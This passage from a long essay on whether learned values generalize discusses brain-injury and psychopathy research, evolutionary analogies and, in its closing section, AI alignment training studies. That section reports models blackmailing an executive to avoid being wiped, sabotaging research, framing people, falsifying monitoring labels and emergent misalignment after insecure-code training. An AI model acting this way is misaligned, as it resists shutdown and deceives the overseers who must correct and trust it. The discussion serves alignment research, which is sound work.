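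But the damaged region is part of the cortex, so it belongs to the cortical learner and not to the fixed circuits. *Values, Valence, and Alignment* quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who describes this region and its neighbour, the orbitofrontal cortex, as the main places where signals of good and bad arrive in the cortex. Activity nearby tracked the value of tea jelly and beetroot custard in the people who had never tasted them. The injury may therefore have destroyed some of the learned values themselves, which are the weights w in w · φ(x), while leaving most of the features in φ intact.

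Millidge could accept all of this without giving the hypothalamus a larger role. The patients are good evidence that knowing what is right and caring about it are partly separable, but they don't show whether caring normally depends on an innate circuit or on values stored in the cortex.

### When the injury comes first

The adult patients had decades to learn what cruelty and honesty are before they were injured. In 1999, neurologists at the University of Iowa described two people who were injured before they had much time to learn this. One, a woman of 20, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other, a man of 23, had had a brain tumour removed at three months. Both seemed to recover well and grew up in stable homes with well-educated parents, who devoted a good deal of time to them. Their siblings developed normally.

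By the age of three, the girl hardly responded to punishment. She later stole from her family, lied constantly, attacked people and dangerously neglected her baby. The boy seemed only somewhat unmotivated and friendless until he left school, but then he ran up debts, stole and threatened people. Neither showed any guilt. The same neurologists had studied more than 25 people who were injured this way as adults. Those people generally didn't steal or attack anyone, and their bad decisions mostly harmed themselves.

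The two also did badly on the tests of social knowledge that adult patients can pass. When they discussed moral dilemmas, they reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. They could think of few ways to settle conflicts between people. Yet their general knowledge, memory and language were normal. In the card game they preferred the bad decks and, like the adult patients, showed no warning response. Their skin responded normally to a sudden loud noise, so they had the innate reaction but hadn't learned to produce it in advance.

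This contrast suggests that a child needs the link to emotion and reward to form value concepts, while an adult can keep the concepts after losing much of the link. That is a problem for Millidge's claim that people acquire value concepts mainly by predicting what others say and do. These two children heard adults praise and blame people as often as their siblings did, and were intelligent enough to notice the pattern. Millidge could reply that goals affect what a learner attends to. A girl who doesn't mind being scolded has little reason to work out what the scolding is about, and after years without friends she will have had fewer chances to learn.

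Later work partly supports the contrast. Of seven patients on the Iowa registry with frontal damage from before about age five, five showed the same combination of poor social functioning and generally normal intelligence. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* describes a comparison of early and adult injuries. Patients injured early were more willing to endorse breaking moral rules for their own benefit, while those injured as adults rejected such acts, as healthy people do. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two further studies in which earlier damage did less harm to general thinking but more to social and moral reasoning.

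The opposite happens with language. Children who lose the entire left cortex early in life often end up with milder language problems than these two had with morality. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* offers a reason that has little to do with reward. Distant parts of the brain may need signals from this region to develop normally, so a small early injury becomes widespread. The two patients also failed a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead, and the woman had trouble learning from feedback in a card-sorting test. They may have had a general difficulty learning from consequences, which was most visible in their morality.

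The moral reasoning test is also open to doubt because it asks people for their own reasons. Someone who cares only about staying out of trouble will mention punishment, even if he knows that other people would mention the victim. The low scores might therefore reflect a lack of caring rather than a lack of knowledge. Nobody seems to have asked these two what most people would say.

### Offenders who gave the usual answers

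Psychopathy also begins early, but usually without any known injury. It is a personality disorder that involves callousness, manipulation and a lack of guilt. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* estimates that it affects about 1 per cent of the population. Clinicians usually diagnose it with the Psychopathy Checklist, scoring a person on 20 traits after an interview and a review of their records. According to *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*, the checklist's author, Robert Hare, sets the threshold at 30 points.

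*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, the title of a paper by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), is the best-known statement of the view that people can know what is right without being moved by it. They tested 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, along with 35 healthy men, on 21 dilemmas from the set that Koenigs and colleagues had used. All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance than directly, and the groups did not differ significantly on either kind of harm. But the psychopathic offenders were less emotional by one measure. In a stressful situation, the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in them.

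If emotion stops most people from choosing to smother the baby, the psychopathic men should have answered like the patients with ventromedial damage. Cima and colleagues conclude that people don't need normal social emotions to judge such dilemmas, but they acknowledge that psychopathic people may still have the emotions these judgments depend on.

The sample is too small to settle this. The psychopathic men were on average more willing to cause harm in eight of the 11 dilemmas where direct harm would benefit others, by 20 to 40 percentage points in four of them. With 14 men, four changed answers would move the group's figure by 29 points, so gaps of that size could be real or due to chance. The researchers also set their threshold for psychopathy at 26, and the group's average score was 27, below Hare's usual cut-off.

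To check for lying, they asked the men directly how important it is to keep promises or not to steal, and again found no significant difference. But a man who lied about his views on the dilemmas could have lied here just as easily.

The second half of the title has less support than the first, because the dilemmas didn't measure caring. The evidence that the men didn't care is their checklist scores, their flat response to stress and their crimes. But the other offenders had committed similar crimes, and about a third of each group had killed someone.

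Both this study and the one by Koenigs and colleagues asked people what they would do, not what is right. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked the two questions separately. They found that people with high levels of psychopathic traits differed from others in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged to be right. This is closer to knowing without caring than anything in the Dutch results, although the participants were students and their choices were hypothetical.

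### Pyjamas in a restaurant

A different kind of test measures whether people can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Wearing pyjamas to a restaurant breaks a convention, which the restaurant could choose to allow, but hitting the waiter would be wrong whatever the restaurant's rules were. Small children can draw this distinction, but in the 1990s the psychologist James Blair found that adult psychopaths tended to treat both as equally forbidden. He took this to mean that they didn't understand morality. However, offenders might also condemn everything as strongly as possible to impress a psychologist.

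In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) asked 109 imprisoned offenders to sort a list of acts into moral and conventional wrongs. They told the offenders that half the acts belonged to each kind, so that no one could look good by calling everything a moral wrong. The offenders' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the acts, and the researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

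The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) that telling people how many acts belong in each group also makes the task easier. He notes that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the offenders' answers, as one would expect if they were relying on how other people use words. The part of the checklist that covers shallow emotion and lack of remorse did predict worse performance. Levy suggests that people sort as many acts as they can by clever guesswork and need their own moral sense for the rest.

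Levy's worry is greater for simpler tasks. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* describes a task in which people sort items such as "theft" and "charity" into wrong and right. Anyone who has heard the words used could do this, but the purchasing manager needs to know much more than the word "bribe" to work out whether a new year's gift is one.

Brain scans suggest that people may reach the same moral judgements in different ways. Cima and colleagues cite a study in which people with psychopathic traits made judgements no different from other people's, but showed less activity in the amygdala, which is important for fear, and more in an area that supports deliberate reasoning. If they were reasoning their way to judgements that other people reach by feeling, they might do well on familiar cases but have less to guide them when no rule fits.

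### Combining the studies

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of moral dilemmas and moral reasoning, with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone who is above average in psychopathy has about a 54 per cent chance of being above average in unusual judgement. The correlation was 0.18 in published samples and 0.03 in unpublished ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The overall figure of 0.14 may therefore be too high.

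These figures are hard to reconcile with the popular idea that psychopaths don't know what morality is, but they are weaker evidence that psychopaths understand it fully. Only about a tenth of the participants were offenders or patients, and most of the rest were students or members of the public who had filled in questionnaires about their own personalities. The results also varied widely between studies. Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as a sign of a moral deficit, which many philosophers would dispute.

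Psychopathy may also be too mixed a category to give one answer. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) reports that its four main components are related to moral decisions in opposing ways, so a total score can hide these relationships. In one small unpublished study that Marshall and colleagues included, the men with the shallowest emotions appealed to advanced moral principles more often than others, while the impulsive and antisocial men did so less often. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect from Levy's argument.

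A second analysis used questionnaires about what people consider when they judge an act. Among 4,294 people, those who were more psychopathic gave less weight to harm, with a correlation of −0.26, and to fairness, with a correlation of −0.17. Psychopathy had no clear relationship with the weight people gave to group loyalty. These questionnaires come closer to measuring what people care about, and the correlation with harm is stronger than the overall one for dilemmas and reasoning. It is still modest, and it relies on self-reports.

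Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, argue that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can learn in words. When they asked separately about causing emotional distress, psychopathy did affect people's judgements. A person who has never minded frightening others may know that murder is wrong and still have a poor understanding of why threatening someone is wrong. If so, the missing emotional response leaves gaps in the person's concept of wrongness, which appear in cases that the familiar rules don't cover.

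### What a clean separation would require

To show that a value concept can exist without its grounding, researchers would first need a more demanding test of the concept. It should use unfamiliar cases like the envelope, give no hint of how many of the acts are wrong, and ask people to predict what others will condemn as well as what they condemn themselves. In an online study described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. People with more psychopathic traits seemed to answer both questions differently from other participants, which is evidence against the simple view that they know exactly what everyone else knows and merely don't care. Researchers would also need an equally difficult test with no moral content, such as predicting which jokes people will find funny, to tell whether a low score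 on the moral test reflects trouble with morality or with social life in general.

Researchers should measure caring separately, using tests that are hard to fake. They could see whether people return an overpayment when they believe nobody will find out, and record how their bodies respond to someone else's pain. They should also check that the same people respond normally to food, money and threats to themselves, since those who don't may have lost much more than their moral concern.

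The cause would also have to be specific, ideally an injury that affected only the fixed reward circuitry or its connections to the cortex. None of these patients had such an injury, and nobody knows exactly what differs in the brain of a psychopath. The salt experiment came closer, because it changed one bodily need and left the rats' knowledge alone. In a human version, researchers would reduce someone's concern for others for an afternoon and test whether she still recognized new kinds of cruelty as well as she had that morning. Even if she did, that would show only that an adult can keep the concept of cruelty for a while without the concern. To learn whether the concept can form without the concern, researchers would have to follow children who showed little concern from the start and ask them each year what they think other people find cruel.

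## Human values in a world they did not evolve in

Healthy people also have to apply their values in unfamiliar conditions, and history has changed those conditions far more than any experimenter could. A child today has much the same brain as a child 100,000 years ago, but she grows up with supermarkets, contraceptives and smartphones. Human knowledge has generalized well to the new conditions, and it caused most of the change. People with much the same brains worked out algebra, medicine and nuclear physics with nobody to teach them. It is harder to say whether their values have generalized as well, because that depends on the standard of success.

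### A designer comes back

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes imagines Ev, a demigod who designed human beings 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted each person to have high inclusive genetic fitness, which roughly means passing on many copies of their genes, through their own children and by helping relatives who share those genes. She had no way to make people want this directly, and nobody then knew what a gene was. So she gave them a powerful learning algorithm and a reward function made of sensible parts. For example, pain would keep them from injuring themselves, and a sweetness detector on the tongue would reward them for eating sugary food, especially when hungry.

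Ev tested the design in the Africa of the time and adjusted it until people passed on their genes about as well as they could. She then left, and when she returns in 2025, three things surprise her. Some people care intensely about matters she could not have foreseen in detail, such as where Jupiter is in the sky. Some have altered what she gave them, taking Ozempic to curb their hunger, Adderall to improve their attention and hormones to prevent pregnancy. And people have filled the world with things that did not exist when she chose their drives, including ice cream, television and fentanyl.

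Caring about Jupiter's position is a poor example of values going wrong, because someone who cares about it usually has a false belief about what the planet does, and would probably stop caring if she gave up that belief. Knowledge doesn't always generalize well either. Astrologers have continued for thousands of years by making predictions too vague to be proven wrong, so they never get the correction that Yudkowsky and Soares relied on in their feedback argument.

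Byrnes says that Ev would be surprised, but not that she would be disappointed. Suppose people replace their DNA with an artificial molecule that protects them from cancer. Ev might be pleased if she wanted them to pass on hereditary material of any kind, but she would be appalled if she cared about DNA in particular. Either goal would have led her to design the same people, so studying them could not show which goal she had. The designer's intention may be undefined in cases the designer never considered, even though it looks like the firmest of the three standards.

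### Ice cream and imaginary mountains

The purchasing manager's beliefs about sweet food are mostly true. She knows where to buy it, which kinds she likes and what it does to her teeth. Her liking for it comes from a drive that Ev installed, and her value function follows that drive closely, so it is accurate by the standard of the reward function. Ev would be less happy, since she chose the drive for a place without ice cream or cola. The manager herself may enjoy dessert with a clear conscience, or she may take Ozempic because she wishes she wanted less of it.

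Ev also gave people a taste for novelty and beauty so that they would explore their surroundings. An open-world video game lets a player spend the weekend exploring mountains from the sofa. His world model is accurate, since he knows the mountains aren't there, but he enjoys them anyway. Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that people play such games for the same reasons that motivated the first hunter-gatherers: to pass the time, enjoy a story, have company and feel competent. A player who wanted a good story and got one has made no mistake by his own standards, though he hasn't explored his surroundings as Ev intended.

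Byrnes thinks these cases are part of a trend towards reward hacking, which means obtaining a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Games, social media and fentanyl all trigger innate drives more strongly and directly than what came before. He thinks people's most cherished values have mostly escaped this so far because they rest on social drives, which technology has been able to trigger only crudely. Puppies trigger these drives a little, and virtual friends may do so much more effectively. The company Character.ai was already claiming 20,000 queries a second when Byrnes wrote. If he is right, friendship may have carried over well into modern life partly because nobody had yet made a convincing substitute for a friend.

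### Contraception and the children people still want

Yudkowsky and Soares both use contraception as an example of values generalizing less well than knowledge. People learned how conception works, and many used that knowledge to have sex without having children.

Sotala replies that the desire for sex was never enough to produce the next generation. A baby needs years of care, so people also needed the desires to have children and to look after them, and they still have both. He cites a 2022 study in which 78 per cent of people had or wanted children.

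Limiting family size isn't new either. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, notes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that devices resembling condoms are at least 5,000 years old. Sotala points to infanticide, which anthropologists have recorded in many foraging societies. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, infanticide followed 54 of 141 births. Foragers must carry small children from camp to camp and tend to have few, while farmers can put children to work and have more. So people seem to have always weighed children against other things they wanted. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that growing wealth is returning people to foragers' habits.

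A critic in the discussion of Sotala's essay accepted that the drives are the same, but objected that they spread because they led to surviving children and now lead to fewer. Sotala agreed, and rejected only the stronger claim that modern people behave in ways wholly unrelated to what evolution shaped them for.

Sotala seems right about that, but his reply is mainly about the reward function. The desires he lists are innate drives, and nobody expected the contraceptive pill to remove them. The learned part is how much a particular couple wants a third child compared with a bigger flat or a quieter life, and that has changed a lot with circumstances.

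### What natural selection favoured

The argument over contraception also depends on what evolution was selecting for. Sotala doubts that it was genetic fitness. He imagines a breeder selecting moths for pale wings, so that each copy of the gene for paleness leaves 45 copies in the next generation and each copy of the gene for darkness leaves 32.5. These figures are the fitness of the two genes, but they only measure how strongly the breeder favoured paleness, and he may never have calculated them. Sotala thinks natural selection likewise favoured particular traits, such as caring about one's children, and people still have those traits. His critic answered that this account works for a breeder but not for birds hunting moths. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths took over from pale ones, and the pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. The favoured colour changed twice,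 but selection always favoured the moths that survived and reproduced.

Cannell accepts fitness as the standard and argues that humanity has done extremely well by it. If a typical species of great ape scores 1, he puts humans above 10,000. In his view, failure would have looked like extinction, and nobody has found the ruins of an earlier species that died out because its intelligence led it to stop breeding.

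His opponent, who writes as TekhneMakre, replied that selection mostly rewards a gene for spreading within its species, whether or not the species grows. Suppose people without a certain gene leave 1 − 0.2p descendants each, where p is the share of the population that carries it, and carriers leave 1.1 times as many. When the gene is rare, carriers leave about 1.1 descendants each and everyone else leaves about 1, so the gene spreads. Once everybody has it, each person leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and the population shrinks by 12 per cent a generation. Someone without the gene would leave only 0.8, so selection keeps it in place. Cannell thinks selection among larger groups holds such genes back.

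Most people fail if the test is whether individuals try to spread their genes. Byrnes remarks that people who truly wanted to do so would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. Soares, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, asks whether his readers would give up enjoying what they see, as a real fitness maximizer would. He grants that perhaps no small change to human psychology would greatly raise a person's fitness, but thinks being human still feels nothing like pursuing fitness. Cannell responds in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue with TekhneMakre, that most individuals in many species never reproduce, so individual failures are to be expected and only the species matters. By the end, TekhneMakre had come to doubt that evolution has a goal anyone could match or miss, since it doesn't plan.

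Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, takes the broadest view. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, she argues that selection in general favours whatever tends to exist, and that humanity might last a very long time and spread across many galaxies. She finds this striking for creatures guided by a collection of old urges. One reader replied that survival and expansion help with almost any goal, so it is unsurprising that people pursue them. This objection also applies to Cannell's population figures. A species that cared only about music would still need farms and medicine, and might become very numerous as a result.

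### People one will never meet

For nearly all of history, nobody could have wiped out a disease. Then people learned what causes smallpox to spread, and within a few generations they had eradicated it. Sotala's critic uses this to show that old drives can lead people to pursue new goals. New knowledge gave people a new way to act on the curiosity, fear of death and concern for others that they had always had. They did not acquire a new urge to eradicate diseases.

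He places drives on a scale from things like blinking, where the drive and the behaviour are almost the same, to altruism and the desire for knowledge, which leave a person to work out the means herself. A new fact can completely change what an abstract drive leads people to do, much as the manager's admiration for kidney donors rose when she learned that the operation was safer.

Sotala thinks people from the distant past would have understood the smallpox campaign. If they had heard of magicians who destroyed a disease forever, they might have cheered, but they might also have wondered why the magicians cured everyone and not just their own tribe. The real extension is this concern for people outside the tribe. The manager has learned that people on other continents are much like her neighbours, and the social drives that make her phone a bereaved friend now also lead her to pay for a stranger's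 vaccination. Many people who do this would call it one of the best things about them. Ev would call it a waste, because saving an unrelated child abroad does nothing for the manager's genes. The manager, on reflection, would say the value has generalized well because it no longer follows what Ev wanted.

Reflection is a less steady standard than this suggests. Sotala also considers a tribal warrior who admires killing in battle and finds office life disgusting. He suggests that the warrior learned to love fighting because it brought him love, respect and power, and that he might come to like modern life if he saw other ways to get these. But the warrior as he is now would regard that change as corruption. It counts as success only if one decides in advance that his deeper drives are his real values and his love of battle is merely a strategy for satisfying them. Someone could also call the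 manager's honesty a mere strategy for satisfying deeper drives.

### Two thousand birds and two hundred thousand

Numbers allow a more direct comparison of what people know with what they value, since any adult knows that 200,000 is more than 2,000. In the early 1990s, a team of economists asked people in shopping malls what they would pay to stop migratory waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. In this method, called contingent valuation, researchers ask people about their willingness to pay, which *Contingent Valuation* defines as the most a person would give for an improvement. Three versions of the questionnaire put the number of birds dying each year at about 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000. The average offers were about $80, $78 and $88, respectively. The study is best known from a 1993 publication. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (2010) give a fuller account in *Measuring nonuse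 damages using contingent valuation*, essentially a reprint of a 1992 monograph.

These offers work out at 4 cents a bird for the smallest number and about a twentieth of a cent for the largest. If willingness to pay grows as a power of the number of birds, N, the exponent is

a = log(88/80) / log(200,000/2,000) ≈ 0.02

Someone who valued every bird equally would offer twice as much for twice as many birds, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 0.02, doubling the number of birds adds a little over 1 per cent to the offer. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's suggested explanation is that people imagine a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and put a price on how that makes them feel. The image is much the same however many birds there are. In terms of w · φ(x), the number of birds is one of the features but has almost no weight.

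However, each person in the study saw only one of the numbers, so the results don't quite show anyone contradicting themselves. A shopper who reads that 2,000 birds die each year may have no idea whether that is a lot. People asked about a small and a large benefit side by side usually do offer more for the larger one. So knowing that more birds are at stake can affect how much people value saving them, but it seems to do so only when they have a comparison.

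Critics also blamed the questionnaires, which described the birds as shares of the whole population, from "much less than 1%" for the smallest number to "about 2%" for the largest. A reader could fairly have taken all of these to mean "not many". The researchers interviewed busy shoppers, and the oil company Exxon, which had an interest in discrediting the method after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, paid for the research. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson reviewed the many similar tests and found that in most of them people offered more when the benefit was larger. The completely flat result therefore looks unusual, though offers seldom come close to rising in proportion to the benefit.

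The amounts people give needn't rise in full proportion to the number of birds to be reasonable, since a household that gives $80 for 2,000 birds can't be expected to find $8,000 for 200,000. Still, most people who saw the three averages together would probably think that something had gone wrong, so this is a failure by their own judgment on reflection. It isn't a failure by the reward function if people are paying for the pleasant feeling of having helped.

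### Turning down a reward

If people always wanted whatever would give them the most reward, a person who heard about cocaine would want to take it. Byrnes observes he doesn't want any, and says a theory of reinforcement learning that predicts otherwise is wrong.

The prediction-error rule shows how the manager can refuse cocaine. Suppose the drug would give her a reward of 50, but what she has heard about addiction and ruined careers has taught her to value taking it at −5. She chooses by the value she has learned, so she declines. Because she never takes the drug, no prediction error corrects her estimate. If she did take it, and each dose closed half the gap, the value would jump from −5 to 22.5 and then to about 36. Under the rule, her refusal rests on an error of 55 units, but she would consider it good sense.

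The manager may correctly believe that cocaine feels wonderful and still not want it. The salt-deprived rats were drawn to the lever as soon as it signalled something their bodies needed, but her predictors have never learned from cocaine, so believing that it feels wonderful may do little to make her want it. This helps explain why never starting is easier than stopping. Former users who stay off a drug are better evidence of a learned value overruling reward, because they have felt the reward and still refuse it.

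A learned value can last by leading a person to avoid the experiences that would change it, which is a problem for the view that learned values must give way to innate drives. Bad values can last in the same way, as when someone who has contempt for a village never visits it.

Some people go further and change the drive itself. The manager who takes Ozempic has decided that she wants to be less hungry, and has used her knowledge of medicine to reduce her hunger.

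Byrnes nevertheless expects cultures to drift towards reward hacking over long periods, even if individuals often resist it. One reason may be that people are born with the drives, but each generation has to learn to resist reward hacking.

### Values framed as concepts

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, suggested a way to sort these cases in a comment on Byrnes's essay. He argues that concepts generalize further than sensory cues because that is what concepts are for. Innate rewards rely on fairly simple sensory signals, so values tied closely to them break down in new surroundings. Educated people who have thought carefully about their goals frame those goals as concepts. Herd expects most such goals to generalize well, though he says they could still go wrong.

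Ice cream and eradicating smallpox fit this well, and so does a 2004 experiment by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich, who asked people how much they would donate to save one panda or four. When dots represented the pandas, people offered considerably more for four than for one. When the researchers used appealing photographs instead, the number made almost no difference. This suggests that the shoppers had trouble because they were responding to an imagined bird, and that they might have done better with a more abstract idea of what was at stake.

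Other cases fit less well. Pain is about as sensory as a drive can be, yet it teaches people to be careful with electric sockets and circular saws, which did not exist when it evolved. The innate response to salt was also correct in rats that had never been seriously short of it. A sensory drive seems to work in new conditions as long as its cue still accompanies the thing that matters. Pain does not warn people of carbon monoxide, so they have to learn to fear the gas through a concept.

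Concepts can also extend a value to cases where it should not apply. The idea of an enemy lets someone hate millions of people he has never met because of a few he has. A warrior's idea of honour can apply to an insult made by telephone as easily as to one made face to face. These values generalize extremely well in the sense that they easily cover new cases. Herd's distinction between concepts and sensory cues doesn't settle whether they are good values to extend.

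Herd's proposal also does not explain what keeps a concept attractive. The people who offered more for four dots than for one must already have cared about pandas, perhaps partly because pandas have round faces and large eyes. If so, sensory cues helped make people care about pandas, and the abstract idea then helped them respond to how many there were. A charity that wants donors to care about strangers and to consider how many there are probably has to use both a photograph and a number.

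The critic's scale of drives raises a further difficulty, because abstract goals make behaviour harder to predict. An abstract goal leaves the means open, so people can pursue it in new ways whenever they learn something new. That is why concern for others could lead people to eradicate smallpox, and why Ev would find it easier to predict when people blink than what they will do for the sake of justice.

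## Language models: values learned mostly from text

If the purchasing manager described the envelope to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, it would probably mention new year customs, company rules on gifts and the supplier's interest in a contract, and advise her to report the money or give it back. The model has never received a gift or felt ashamed. It learned about both suppliers and honesty from the same text, in the same network.

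A language model is first pretrained: a network adjusts billions of internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. It could hardly predict novels, court reports and advice columns well without concepts of honesty and cruelty. Developers then turn the network into an assistant. They may train it on examples of good replies, or use reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the model's own replies. They usually then freeze the network, so nothing it does afterwards changes what it has learned. Unlike an agent that keeps learning from reward, a frozen model gets no reward from its conversations with users.

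A frozen model has nothing like a hypothalamus, so grounding here can only mean the connection that training left between a concept and the model's behaviour. A value that has spread to a new case by resemblance also can't fade in such a model, because its weights no longer change, unlike the manager's dislike of the hidden spider. Language models should therefore be a fairly easy case for the view that values generalize well.

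In 2019, leading AI researchers were still debating whether anyone could get a machine to understand human values. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) describes how pretraining on human text has since eased that worry. In it, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who quit his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, says models now understand human values "fairly innately". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, adds that they also inherit many humanlike motivations from the text. Few people now dispute that models understand human values, but the claim about their motivations is more contested.

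### What each view predicts

If Millidge is right, a modest amount of training should attach good conduct to concepts the model already learned in pretraining, and that conduct should carry over to tasks that look quite different. Explaining to the model why an action is good should also help, since he hoped trainers could say in plain language what a reward was for.

On the opposing view, training connects a concept to behaviour mainly in the kinds of situation that the training covers. In other situations, the model would still be able to say which act is honest but would choose it less reliably. A little further training could also reverse the connection without making the model forget what honesty is. This prediction belongs more to Soares and Yudkowsky than to Byrnes, whose theory is about brains.

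Both views expect a language model to answer moral questions well, so the useful evidence comes from comparing how its conduct and its knowledge change as tasks become less like its training.

### Refusals, reasons and advice

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, an AI reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair, even though they often recognized in their written reasoning that this might be blackmail. They argued that the AI's assigned goal was too important to give up.

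*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of the training in good conduct that Anthropic gave its Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in these dilemmas the model was acting on its own and using tools. They think Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in such stories behave. Its good conduct in chat had not carried over to situations where it acted on its own. But its skill with tools is not a fair comparison, because other training had probably covered that directly.

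The researchers then compared ways to fix the problem, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4. This model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. In one approach, they generated scenarios closely resembling the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts, some 30 million tokens, in which the assistant never misbehaved. This reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.

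Next they generated new replies to such scenarios with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. In these replies the assistant still refused to misbehave, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of refusing instead of ignoring the chance. Training on these replies lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and training on nearly three times as much such data lowered it to about 1 per cent.

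The most efficient training set looked the least like the tests. Its examples have the user facing the dilemma and the AI only giving advice, for example on how to settle a copyright dispute. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests that included reasons. The model trained on advice also misbehaved least in a broader automated assessment.

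Training on plain refusals probably taught the model so little because the refusals were consistent with many different rules. An assistant that doesn't blackmail Kyle may be avoiding blackmail, ignoring gossip or just getting on with its work, much as the manager's childhood rewards were consistent with both honesty and pleasing people. Stating the reason for a refusal narrows the possibilities, as Millidge hoped. A language model also often writes out its options before it acts, so changing how it reasons can change what it does. After the advice training, a model in the Kyle scenario considered five options at length, called blackmail a betrayal of basic ethical principles and accepted being shut down.

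The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing it, Claude rewrote each reply to match Anthropic's constitution, which explains how the company wants Claude to behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the model still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time, so training on ordinary advice had almost no effect.

Anthropic had also used near-copies of the tests in training a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen. Two networks can do equally well on their training data but work out their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on other inputs.

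Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail tests, although Kutasov and colleagues warn that it might still do harm in other scenarios. Two months later, Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI and coached whistleblowers.

### Documents about well-behaved machines

Developers can also try to instil values through synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one language model writes thousands of articles, stories or textbook pages that take something for granted, and another model trains on them as if they were more pretraining text. Kutasov and colleagues did this with documents about the constitution and with stories in which AIs behave admirably. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, yet the best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

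Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to give better answers to open questions about values and to blackmail less. But reinforcement learning later improved recall without improving those answers, and Kutasov and colleagues could not fully explain why.

The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap persisted in Opus 4.5. In another experiment, Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The different name is very unlikely to have changed what the model knew about sabotage. The model seems to have learned good conduct partly as the conduct of a particular character, and it did not always act as that character.

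OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. They trained the first on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, the second on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and the third on neither set. All three then received the same further training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions but no safety training. They ended up about equally capable.

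On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the first version did best and the second worst. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety. In most tests of ordinary chat, the two versions trained on documents scored about the same. The version trained on good examples did better on a blackmail test, but the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The three versions did not differ overall when they worked as agents, for instance on coding problems they could pass only by cheating.

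With either kind of document, the models' chat scores were at least as good as those of the version without documents. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI misconduct, whether the AI in them gives in or resists, makes the subject more salient to a model, which may help later training. In terms of w · φ(x), the documents may have strengthened the relevant features in φ without determining whether their weights in w were positive or negative. If so, the models learned what the choice was about but not which side to take, which is close to what the opposing view predicts.

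The effect of Anthropic's documents was more lasting and persisted through later reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. Anthropic's documents also described the character that the model would later play, while OpenAI's were about other AIs. The presence of reasons can't explain the difference, because OpenAI's documents also included each AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative. OpenAI calls its results preliminary and says that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Anthropic saw an effect from 14 million tokens of stories, but it measured that effect before any reinforcement learning.

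### Bad medical advice that spread

Training sometimes changes a model's behavior much more broadly than intended. In 2025, researchers found that models trained to write insecure code began to give harmful advice, deceive people and sabotage safety research, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Zershaaneh Qureshi's 2026 interview with Owain Evans, whose team studies the effect, covers a case in which the training data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

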